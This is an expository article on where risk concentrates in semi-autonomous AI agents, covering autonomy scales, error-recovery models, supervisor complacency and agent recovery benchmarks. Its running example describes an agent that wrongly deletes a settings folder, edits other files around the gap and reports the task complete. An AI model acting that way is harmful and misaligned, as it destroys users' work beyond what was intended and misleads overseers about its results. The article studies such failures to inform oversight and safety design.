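# Risk concentration in semi-autonomous AI systems that cannot recover from their own errors

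## What semi-autonomous systems are, and three claims about where their risk lies

A semi-autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out part of a task on its own while a person keeps some control over it. Examples include aircraft autopilots, cars that steer themselves on motorways, and many AI agents, which are programs in which a large language model (software that produces text and code) plans a series of steps towards a goal and then takes them. Suppose a programmer asks such an agent to tidy a project folder and allows it to change files without asking first. The agent mistakes a folder of settings for old copies and deletes it. Nothing breaks at first, and the agent edits a dozen other files so that they no longer refer to the missing folder, then reports that the job is complete. Two days later the project's software will not start, and by then a good deal of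 later work has been built on the mistaken deletion.

The deletion was a small mistake that did serious damage because no person or system corrected it in time. Even before AI agents existed, people suspected that risk is concentrated in systems like this one, which are free to act on their mistakes but poor at noticing, stopping or undoing them. Testing that suspicion requires a clear definition of "autonomous", which can mean several things.

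### Permission, ability and reliability

Granted autonomy is how far a system is permitted to choose and carry out actions without a person's approval. Whoever deploys the system sets it, sometimes with one line in a settings file. Ability is what the system can do, and reliability is how often it does that correctly. A thermostat has full permission to switch the boiler on and off, very little ability, and excellent reliability. A leading language model behind a chat window might be able to reorganise a company's database but have no permission to access it.

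The difference matters for risk because a system's permission to act can change overnight while its ability stays the same. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, score autonomy separately because two equally capable systems can differ greatly in risk depending on how autonomously they act. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the same distinction to a much larger risk. They reject the simple inference that more capable AI is more dangerous, and treat capability, autonomy, outside access, safeguards and the capacity to recover as distinct factors.

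Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, uses an older term, "degree of automation", for how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to carrying out the action. A program that does every part of a job but waits for a click before anything takes effect has a high degree of automation and very little granted autonomy.

### The scales

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 work on remote-controlled submarines, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which already discussed human supervision of "semiautonomous systems". According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they proposed their levels to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never meant them as guidance for design. The wording that later became standard has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything.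 At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and reports only when its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. The most important step for granted autonomy is from level 5 to level 6, because the computer can then act when the person doesn't respond.

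A single number for a system's level of automation doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage gets its own level. A medical scanner that highlights suspicious spots is high on the first two stages and low on the others, while an airbag is high on all four.

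The engineering standards body SAE International sorts driving automation in cars into six levels, from 0 to 5. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* defines them by the roles of the human user, the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. The level depends on which feature is switched on, so one car can be at Level 1 in town and Level 2 on the motorway.

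- Level 0 leaves all the driving to the person, and Level 1 automates either steering or speed.
- Level 2 automates both, but the driver supervises throughout and must be ready to take over "with or without warning", as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* puts it.
- At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, and the person may stop watching but must respond when the system requests a takeover.
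- At Level 4 the system handles its own failures within its set conditions, and at Level 5 those conditions have no limits.

A 2021 revision renamed Levels 1 and 2 "driver-support systems" and kept "automated driving" for Levels 3 to 5, according to Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation* (2021). According to SAE International's summary, the revision also allowed for some automated fallback even at Level 3, which slightly blurs the boundary with Level 4.

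There is no agreed standard for AI agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels, ranked by how much the language model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the "simple processor", the program only prints the model's output. In a "router", the model picks between two paths that a developer wrote. In a "tool call", the model determines how a function runs, for instance by supplying its inputs. In a "multi-step agent", the model decides which functions to run, when to run them, and whether to continue, while people decide only which functions exist. At the highest level, the "fully autonomous agent", the model writes new code and runs it.

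### One agent, several verdicts

Suppose the tidying agent can write and run its own commands on a command line, but the programmer must approve each one. This agent is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, in the middle. On Toh and Jain's scale of 0 to 4, it is at 1 (tool use under human confirmation) or 2 (longer plans with human checkpoints). It is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' five levels, because the model writes and executes new code. Yet the same paper describes semi-autonomous systems as those over which people retain some control, and a programmer who can refuse any command does retain some.

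Without the approvals, the agent moves to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because it acts and then reports. It moves to about level 3 on Toh and Jain's scale, a level they reserve for long operation with delegated authority. Its level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale does not change, although the programmer has given up the only check on the agent. SAE's levels apply only by loose analogy. A programmer who has to watch the screen and step in unprompted has the driver's role at Level 2, which SAE does not count as automated driving.

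So "semi-autonomous" does not refer to a fixed level of autonomy, and anyone who holds that the middle is dangerous has to say which scale they mean. Apart from SAE's, which specifies who takes over when the system cannot cope, the scales also don't account for what happens after a mistake, so an agent with perfect backups gets the same score as one with no backups.

### Errors and the ways back from them

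An error is a wrong state of the system or its task that may lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the system stops delivering what its users rely on. In the example, the error began with the deletion and the failure came two days later, when the program would not start, so correcting the error during those two days could have prevented the failure.

Self-recovery means the system fixes the error through its own later reasoning and actions, without outside help. For example, the agent could have run the program after tidying, seen it crash, and rebuilt the settings. Rollback means returning the system and its surroundings to a recorded earlier state, for instance by restoring last night's copy of the folder. The two can overlap, as when an agent notices its error and restores the copy itself. The human fallback is the person whose job is to notice a failure and take over.

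All of these have a time limit, the recovery window, which is the time between an error and the point after which nobody can prevent or undo its harm. An action is irreversible if no means available in the setting can undo its effects, and its recovery window closes almost as soon as it takes effect. Irreversibility therefore depends on the setting as much as on the action. Deleting a file, for example, is irreversible only if there is no backup.

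### Bainbridge and Norman

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is a classic source for the worry about the human fallback. It looked mainly at process plants such as chemical works. Designers who think operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they could not automate. In practice, operators monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and automation makes both harder. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-experienced operator may be inexperienced after months of monitoring. Takeovers usually happen when something is already wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would sometimes come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel, but in an emergency there is no time for that.

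Monitoring is no easier, Bainbridge argues, citing vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. The paper's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge argues that the operator may matter more as the control system becomes more advanced, while the job gets harder to do well. The paper does not identify a level of automation at which risk peaks.

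The claim that risk peaks comes from *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989; published in 1990). Its main example is a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it reached the limit of its controls. The crew then had no time to work out the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman suggests that a first officer flying by hand would probably have remarked on having to correct more and more, and the crew would have started looking for the reason.

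Norman attributes the failure to a lack of feedback and argues that automation itself was not the cause. No automation was involved in a 1979 commuter crash on Cape Cod, in which the captain became incapacitated during the landing approach, possibly dead of a heart attack. The first officer did not notice because this captain rarely answered calls anyway. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

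Norman argues that so much automation gives poor feedback because it has an intermediate level of intelligence. It is powerful enough to take over control but too weak to handle every abnormality or report usefully on its own condition. He says designers should make it either less intelligent or more so. Equipment that never failed and could handle every situation would need no human operator and therefore no feedback.

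Norman's "middle" refers to an intermediate level of ability, which is easy to miss when the argument is applied to systems that differ mainly in what they have permission to do. Norman's later accounts also move the point of greatest danger from halfway to just short of full automation, which is a different prediction. In a later essay, Norman summarised the old paper as saying that automation was most dangerous when it was "mostly there", because supervisors learn complacency. *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (Norman, 2016) likewise puts the greatest danger where the job is mostly automated, and adds that drivers have far less time than pilots. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 900 feet in the ten seconds a driver needs to notice and understand an anomaly.

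A recent blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents that do office work while a human operator watches and may intervene. Mitchell and colleagues, writing about the same kind of software, reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Norman's. They find the balance of risk and benefit more favourable in semi-autonomous systems than in fully autonomous ones, though they say this depends on the task and on what the human actually does.

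### Three claims

The steady-rise claim is that risk grows with every increase in autonomy. A test would keep the system, task and setting fixed and change only how much the system may do without approval. If the claim is right, expected harm should rise at each step. Mitchell and colleagues are its clearest defenders. They collected descriptions of agents from products, industry surveys and research, sorted them by the values at stake, and reasoned through how each value fares as autonomy rises. On accuracy, for example, they argue that a language model's mistakes lead to a badly chosen tool at the lower levels and to cascading errors in a multi-step agent. They grant that some benefits rise too, so the claim doesn't settle whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Finding that removing an approval step left harm unchanged or reduced it would count against the claim. This could happen if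 waiting for approval delayed an urgent correction, or if the handover to a person caused accidents of its own.

The middle-peak claim is that risk is highest at intermediate levels of automation or reliability and falls beyond them. A system can do more of a task without doing it more dependably, so risk could peak along one scale but not the other. The claim would be weakened if harm kept rising up to the most automated or most reliable systems, or if it fell throughout the range. Testing the claim requires data from beyond the supposed peak, because a peak and a steady rise would look the same in records that stop at partial automation.

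The mismatch claim holds that risk is highest wherever granted autonomy exceeds the ability to recover, at whatever level that occurs. The ability to recover combines self-recovery, rollback and human fallback. Autonomy exceeds it to the extent that a system is permitted to take actions whose errors no person or mechanism in the setting would catch and repair within the recovery window. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a closely related "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to understand, constrain and interrupt them. The mismatch claim differs in starting from what a system is permitted to do rather than what it can do, and Sienicki and Sienicki model recovery after a catastrophe separately. They also concede that neither side of their gap has an agreed measure, which is also true of the mismatch claim.

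Evidence would count against the mismatch claim if it showed that systems with poor recovery did no worse than others with equal permissions, or that tested backups and a competent watcher did not reduce losses in some setting. The claim also becomes circular if investigators infer from every accident that recovery was inadequate, because then no accident can count against it. To avoid this, they have to measure the ability to recover beforehand.

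A single experiment could in principle distinguish the three claims. It would run the tidying agent in two copies of the same project, one with a working snapshot before every command and one with no snapshots, and widen the agent's permissions step by step in both. If the steady-rise claim is right, losses will rise in both copies. If the middle-peak claim holds for permission as well as for automation, losses will rise and then fall in both. If the mismatch claim is right, losses will rise steeply only in the copy without snapshots, provided that a snapshot can restore what the agent damages.

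## How errors, recovery and supervision combine into risk

Suppose the tidying agent takes 200 actions a day and one in a hundred of them is an error, which makes two errors a day. If the agent puts 55% of its errors right on its own, 0.9 a day remain. If the programmer fails to correct a fifth of those in time, 0.18 a day do their damage, and at an average of $500 each the agent's mistakes cost about $90 a day. These figures are invented, but the sum works for any semi-autonomous system:

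expected loss = n × e × (1 − r) × m × L

- n is the number of actions the system takes in the period.
- e is the probability that an action causes an error.
- r is the probability that the system recovers from an error by itself.
- m is the miss probability, the chance that the human fallback fails to correct a remaining error within the recovery window.
- L is the average loss from an error that nobody corrects.

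Rollback is not a separate factor in the formula because it acts through m and L. A recent backup lowers m by giving the programmer more time to fix the error, and it can lower L by reducing the damage from a whole project to an afternoon's work. Halving any factor halves the loss. The factor for self-recovery is 1 − r, so raising r from 90% to 95% halves the loss, as does raising it from 50% to 75%.

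The multiplication is exact if investigators measure each factor only on what remains after the earlier ones, so that m, for instance, covers only the errors the system did not fix. In practice the numbers tend to come from separate studies, and multiplying them assumes that the factors are independent. This means that the errors a system fails to fix are no harder for a person to spot than the ones it fixes, and that the errors people miss do no more damage than the ones they catch. The model also assumes that changing one factor leaves the others unchanged, and that the tenth error does as much new damage as the first. Errors need not be independent of one another, because an average error rate is enough to calculate an average loss.

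The steady-rise claim holds if removing an approval step raises m and no other factor falls enough to offset it. The middle-peak claim requires one factor to worsen faster than the others improve, but only over part of the range. Under the mismatch claim, loss is large wherever (1 − r) × m is high and a system may take many actions or very harmful ones.

### When better reliability raises the risk

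If n, r and L stay fixed, the loss is proportional to e × m. Suppose errors become ten times rarer. If the supervisor is as alert as before, the loss also falls to a tenth. If the supervisor becomes three times as likely to miss an error, it still falls to three tenths. The loss rises only if m grows more than tenfold. The general condition comes from taking logarithms and differentiating:

d ln(loss) / d ln e = 1 + d ln m / d ln e

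A fall in the error rate e raises the loss when the right-hand side is negative, or equivalently when −d ln m / d ln e is greater than 1. This happens when the miss probability m rises by a larger factor than e falls.

Bainbridge's points that skills fade and monitoring is dull are reasons to expect m to rise, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents. Whether m rises fast enough to outweigh the gain in reliability has to be measured.

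The supervisor's probability of missing an error cannot exceed 1, so the rise has to end. Once the supervisor misses every error, any further reduction in errors lowers the loss proportionally. The ceiling also limits how wide the dangerous range can be. A supervisor who initially misses one error in ten can become at most ten times worse, so the loss must be below its starting level once errors are more than ten times rarer. The range can be much wider if the supervisor initially misses almost nothing.

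The best-known illustration is the robotic car in *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains AI safety and mathematics. When the car decides correctly 99% of the time, the driver has to grab the wheel about once a day, and so stays alert and in practice. At 99.99%, the driver has to step in on only one day in a hundred. Watching the car feels pointless, the driver's skills decline, and after a couple of months the car crashes. At 100%, the driver also relaxes, but this is harmless because the car makes no wrong decisions.

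These frequencies imply about 100 decisions a day. Arbital gives no miss probabilities, so those in the table below are assumptions. The third car, which replaces the perfect one, is also an assumption. The car never corrects itself in this example (r = 0).

| Correct decisions | Errors per day | Assumed miss probability (m) | Average time between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 days |
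| 99.99% | 0.01 | 0.5 | 200 days |
| 99.9999% | 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 days |

The second car makes errors one-hundredth as often as the first, but its driver is 5,000 times as likely to miss each one, so it crashes 50 times as often. The third car with a sleeping driver is as safe as the first car with a superb driver.

The valley depends heavily on that driver, who catches 9,999 errors out of 10,000. If the driver of the 99% car caught only 19 out of 20, they would crash every 20 days, and moving to the 99.99% car would make crashes ten times rarer even if they then missed half its errors. The 99.99% car is the more dangerous of the two only if its driver is over 100 times as likely to miss an error. A valley is therefore possible, but researchers would have to measure m at both levels of reliability to show that a real one exists. All three cars have the same permission to act, so the example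 provides no evidence about intermediate levels of granted autonomy.

### What self-recovery does over a long task

An agent that works alone for hours has no supervisor to catch its errors, so self-recovery matters most on long tasks. Suppose a task has N steps and a single unrepaired error ruins it. The chance of success is then

(1 − e × (1 − r))^N

With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent that never recovers completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If it repairs 55% of its errors, it succeeds 64% of the time. If it repairs 90%, which has the same effect as making a tenth as many errors, it succeeds 90% of the time. The chance of success falls to one half at 69 steps with no recovery, 154 steps with 55% of errors repaired, and 693 steps with 90% repaired. The 55% rate is realistic, as *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that agents doing office and web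 tasks resolved 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%, without help.

The formula treats every error as either repaired at once or fatal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly richer model in which a run can be clean, contaminated or failed beyond repair. In the paper's illustrative example, at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if contamination is never repaired, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step.

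In this model, an agent recovers if repair happens before final failure. With a 25% chance of repair and a 5% chance of final failure per step, repair comes first in five cases out of six, so r in the simple formula is about 0.83. In a setting where contaminated runs failed at 25% per step, the same agent would recover only half the time. A self-recovery rate measured in one setting therefore may not apply in another with a shorter recovery window.

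### Whether agents have a half-life

An influential account of why agents fail at long tasks also assumes a fixed chance of failure per step. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, records how long software tasks take people and how often agents complete them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that success on METR's tasks falls with length roughly as it would if the agent had the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a half-life of one hour should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It should reach 80% only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, or 20 minutes, and 99% only on tasks about a seventieth as long, or less than a minute.

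Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that a task is a chain of subtasks which must all succeed, and that current agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The inference about recovery is weak, because agents that recover well and agents that recover badly produce curves of the same shape as long as the chance of recovery stays the same throughout the task. An agent that repairs 90% of its errors still has a constant failure rate, but its half-life is ten times longer than if it repaired none.

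The data did not fit a half-life perfectly either. METR's own report, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the task length agents could manage at 80% success was four to six times shorter than at 50%, whereas a constant failure rate predicts about three times. People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, though a mixture of people with different abilities would produce the same effect.

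In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. This conclusion is based on a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve. If the curve's shape parameter, k, equals 1, the risk of failure per minute is constant, and if k is below 1, the risk falls during the task. The estimates of k were below 1 for every agent and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. The Weibull curve implies higher success than a constant rate would on tasks longer than the 50% point, and lower success on shorter ones. It also puts the task length for 99% success at a twentieth of what METR's curve gives, and Ord says the data are not enough to tell which curve is right.

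Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves cannot establish that risk falls within a task, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent starts equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, and each hour fails half of the remaining hard ones and 5% of the remaining easy ones. Its overall failure rate is 27.5% in the first hour, 20.5% in the second and 15% in the third. The overall rate falls because hard tasks fail sooner and leave mostly easy ones, even though the rate for each task is constant. Ord's original paper had mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

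Running the same task more than once helps separate the two explanations. If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks because the other half are beyond it, two attempts at the same task will always have the same outcome. If it has a 50% chance of completing each task, the outcomes will match only half the time. Zhao found no evidence of falling risk in METR's repeated runs. For the most capable models, risk instead appeared to rise during a task, in all five such models in METR's first data release and nine of ten in the second. This result is fragile, because in the second release it disappeared for all ten models when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

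It also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, using 24-step problems that were the first half of 48-step problems. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. A second model, tested at 48 and 96 steps, lost 31.5 percentage points. The largest single cause of the drop in both models was the longer list of numbers in the instructions. Chains of arithmetic are very different from agent work, but the experiments show that e can depend on the length of the task, so a 1% error rate on short tasks may underestimate the rate on long ones.

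One error may also make others more likely. Wang and colleagues report that a GPT-4 coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks could explain both the first failure and the later ones. But they also cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers planted wrong answers in its history, which suggests that errors can cause further errors. If so, errors cluster. For the same average error rate, more runs are then free of errors, but the runs that go wrong contain several.

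### More trust, more actions and higher stakes

The discussion so far assumes that the number of actions and the stakes stay the same as the system improves. In practice, people give more work to a system they trust. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how customers use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggests that better models were not the only cause.

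Because n, m and L can all respond to reliability, loss rises as e falls if their product grows by a larger factor than e shrinks. The peak is therefore no longer guaranteed to end, because n and L have no ceiling. If the owner of the 99.9999% car puts ten of them on the road, there will be a crash every 1,000 days instead of every 10,000. Each decision is as safe as before, and the owner gets ten times as much driving, but the total loss is ten times higher.

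Growth in L is harder to see, because an average can hide a few actions that cause very large losses. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions taken through its programming interface as irreversible. If errors were equally common among reversible and irreversible actions, and an irreversible error caused 1,000 times the loss of a reversible one, that 0.8% would account for almost 90% of the expected loss. An owner who trusts an agent enough to let it email customers or change a live database may raise L a great deal while hardly changing n.

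Anthropic also has evidence that people can trust an agent and still pay attention to it. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, and Anthropic interprets this as a switch from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. However, the interruption rate doesn't show how m changed, because it doesn't count the errors that went unnoticed. Interventions per session inside the company, which fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, are ambiguous for the same reason. If people intervene only to correct errors, the expected number of interventions is n × e × (1 − r) × (1 − m), which falls both when the agent makes fewer mistakes and when people miss more of them. Success on the hardest internal tasks doubled over the same period, so fewer mistakes is the likelier explanation in this case. In general, telling the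 two explanations apart requires a count of the errors that nobody caught.

### When one blind spot defeats every check

The agent in the running example deleted the settings because it took them for old copies. If it still believes this when it reviews its work, it will find nothing wrong, and its report that it removed some old copies will reassure the programmer. One misunderstanding will then have caused the error, prevented self-recovery and raised the miss probability.

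Multiplying average rates can badly understate the risk when the agent and the person supervising it miss the same errors. Take 1,000 errors, of which 900 are obvious and 100 are hidden. The agent fixes 90% of the obvious ones and the person misses 10% of what is left, so 9 get through. Neither can see the hidden ones, so all 100 get through, for a total of 109. Measured separately on all 1,000 errors, the agent would leave 19% unfixed and the person would miss 19%. Multiplying the two rates gives 36 errors, about a third of the true number. Training the person to catch every obvious error would only reduce the total from 109 to 100.

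A machine can also make people miss things they would have noticed without it. Alberdi and colleagues give the example of a computer that highlights targets on a radar screen. If it fails to highlight one, even an experienced operator may miss it. Automated checkers have a similar weakness because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they often work from the same information as the agent they check. But more information would not always have helped. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it.

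The dependence can also reduce risk. If the supervisor is good at catching the errors the agent cannot detect, fewer errors get through than the separate rates suggest. Two checks catch the most errors when they have opposite weaknesses, fewer when they are independent, and the fewest when they share the same weakness.

### A Bayesian framework and the middle peak

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a more compact version of the loss model. For a single decision,

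expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

Here F is a failure of the system, H is harm, A is the level of automation from 0 to 1, and S is the severity of the harm. P(F) corresponds roughly to e and the severity term to L. The middle term, the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, covers everything in (1 − r) × m. In the paper's invented example, a lender's system handles 1,000 loan applications a month and fails on 3% of them, and each failure that leads to harm costs $50,000. If 85% of failures lead to harm under high automation, the lender loses $1,275,000 a month. If human reviewers reduce that share to 15%, it loses $225,000.

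The framework separates the quality of the model from the safeguards around it, and Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations spend too much on model quality. To make the middle term measurable, they equate it with the probability that a faulty output takes effect, assuming that harm is then certain. This leaves out recovery after the action. The tidying agent's deletion took effect at once, but for two days a backup could have prevented the harm.

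The framework's automation score, A, is the highest of three ratings: how much authority the system has to decide (0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves, 1 if the system decides), how hard it is to override, and how slowly anyone detects a failure. A never falls when all three ratings rise or stay the same, but the probability of harm could still peak at a middle value of A. Srivastava and Sah say that the shape of the curve relating the two is unknown, though they predict that higher automation will go with a higher probability of harm. Their proof that a best level of automation exists also assumes that the curve is convex, or bends upwards. A convex curve is always highest at one of its ends, so this assumption rules out a peak in the middle.

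The complacency valley also fails to appear for another reason. All three robotic cars make their own decisions, so each gets an authority rating of 1. The score A takes the highest rating, so it is 1 for each car however alert the driver is. The framework therefore gives all three cars the same probability of harm, whereas the valley requires probabilities of 0.0001, 0.5 and 1, and it predicts that crashes become rarer as the car improves. Srivastava and Sah do not apply the rule strictly themselves. They give the trading firm Knight Capital's 2012 system a score of about 0.9, although they describe its order execution as fully autonomous, which should make the score 1.

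Keeping the three ratings separate would solve this, because slower detection by a bored driver could then raise the probability of harm. But it would conflict with another assumption, that the failure rate and the level of automation are independent. In the valley, the driver detects failures more slowly because the car fails less often. The formula still gives the right loss for any one car, but a manufacturer could no longer assume that the driver will stay as vigilant when the car becomes more reliable.

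## How often AI agents notice and repair their own errors

The self-recovery rate r in the loss formula combines three steps: an error occurs, the agent recognises it, and the agent corrects it. The tidying agent did not recognise its error. Even if it had seen the program crash, it could still have failed to correct the error, for example by suppressing the error message and leaving the folder missing. Better feedback would help an agent recognise errors but might not help it correct them, so whether feedback improves recovery depends on which step fails.

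### Recovery in office and web tasks

The 52% recovery rate quoted earlier comes from ReInBench, a dataset that records the three steps separately. Duan and colleagues built it from 1,259 traces, or step-by-step records of agents' work. In 986 of them, an agent used a desktop computer to browse, edit documents and spreadsheets, or move data between applications, and in the other 273 an agent used websites. All the errors arose during the agents' work rather than being planted.

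Two language models labelled the traces independently. For each error, they marked where it began, where the agent showed it had recognised the problem, and where the agent resolved it. Three researchers then checked every label, and re-read the whole trace together whenever the two models' labels differed. In one example, an agent typed a departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake on the next step, and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

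Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors on the desktop tasks (54.8%) and from 66 of 201 on the web tasks (32.8%). The web agent used a different model and different control software, so the gap does not show that websites are harder. Its traces also lacked screenshots, which left the annotators with less evidence of recovery. The last column of the table below is calculated from the published counts.

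| Model and setting | Traces | Errors per trace | Errors recovered | Unrepaired errors per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 304 | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 339 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 343 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unrepaired because it made fewer errors, so recovery rate alone is a poor basis for choosing between them. The differences in recovery rate were similar when the comparison was limited to tasks where all three desktop models made errors: 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi K2.5.

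The models also tended to succeed on different tasks. Of the shared tasks on which at least one model repaired all its errors, all three did so on 7.8%, and exactly one did so on 52.9%. A second model might therefore catch some errors the first misses, though Duan and colleagues did not test this.

When agents recovered from an error, they usually did so quickly, with a median delay of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. They typically recognised an error in about one step, and within two more steps they fixed 73.3% of the desktop errors they had visibly recognised. But the slowest recoveries took 78 steps on the desktop and 48 on the web. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of recognising the error. For example, it might have stopped switching between two product pages and picked the right product.

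These delays cover only errors that the agents repaired, so the median can be short even if many errors last to the end. At least half of the desktop recoveries came within two steps, so a desktop error that lasts longer has at most about a 38% chance of recovery. Waiting a few steps before intervening is sensible if the action is harmless, but useless if the recovery window closes immediately.

ReInBench provides little evidence about such actions, because most of its tasks are harmless, such as reformatting a document or looking up a flight. It also counts an error as resolved once the error no longer obstructs the task, even if its effects elsewhere remain. The models tested are from 2025 and early 2026, so the percentages are out of date for the strongest current agents.

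### Why repairing some of the errors helped so little

Among the 727 traces that contained errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they repaired every error, 18.0% of those where they repaired some, and 20.6% of those where they repaired none. Repairing some errors was no better than repairing none. Traces in both groups still had at least one unrepaired error, which is often enough to make a task fail. The partly repaired traces also contained at least two errors each, so their tasks may have been harder.

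If each error independently has a 55% chance of repair, an agent that makes three errors repairs them all only 17% of the time. An increase in the repair rate r that comes entirely from easy errors may therefore do little to raise the task completion rate. About a fifth of the traces with unrepaired errors still succeeded, so the simple formula for long tasks, which assumes that any unrepaired error makes the task fail, is too strict.

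*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test of business spreadsheet work, found a similar gap between fixing an error and completing the task correctly. On financial modeling tasks where it ran into errors, MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 47% of them but got only 9% fully right. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one in 50% and got 45% fully right. MiniMax M2.5 was fixing the immediate error in work that was already too flawed for that to make it correct.

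### Repeated errors, and predicting which will last

Duan and colleagues examined whether repairing one error helps an agent handle later ones. They paired each repaired error with every later error in the same trace, which gave 613 pairs. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of pairs where both errors were of the same type and 47.5% of pairs where the types differed. The second figure is no better than the overall average. When agents did recover from the later error, they took no more steps than they had for the earlier one in 79.4% of same-type pairs and 52.5% of different-type pairs.

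Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked before. But selection could produce the same result, because the first error in every pair is one that the agent repaired, and a later error of the same type is likely to be easy for that agent too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give agents the same later error with and without the earlier experience.

A supervisor would benefit most from knowing, as soon as an error occurs, whether the agent will repair it. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor, ReCoF, to estimate this. Its input is the goal and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. It combines patterns learned from past recoveries with a language model's assessment of the current case. On 238 errors from tasks not used in its training, ReCoF identified 74.7% of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to repair, 64.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5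 and 58.9% for Kimi K2.5. A language model asked directly identified 56.6%, 56.5% and 44.4%, respectively. Around three in ten of ReCoF's warnings were false alarms.

A supervisor who relied on ReCoF would therefore still miss between a quarter and two fifths of the lasting errors. In practice the supervisor would miss more, because Duan and colleagues gave ReCoF the step that contained the error, and a deployed system would have to find that step itself. They also did not test whether intervening based on ReCoF's output leads to more completed tasks.

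### Errors with and without an error message

Recovery rates in other tests from 2026 range from 70% to almost zero. Much of the difference depends on whether the environment makes the error visible. In *LH-Bench* (2026), three coding agents turned visual designs into working websites and corrected 70.3% of 590 errors themselves. Most were failed tool calls, caused by problems such as a missing file or a refused permission. The agents recovered from over 85% of errors when a compiler or similar tool gave precise feedback, but from only 17% when the signals were ambiguous and concerned configuration.

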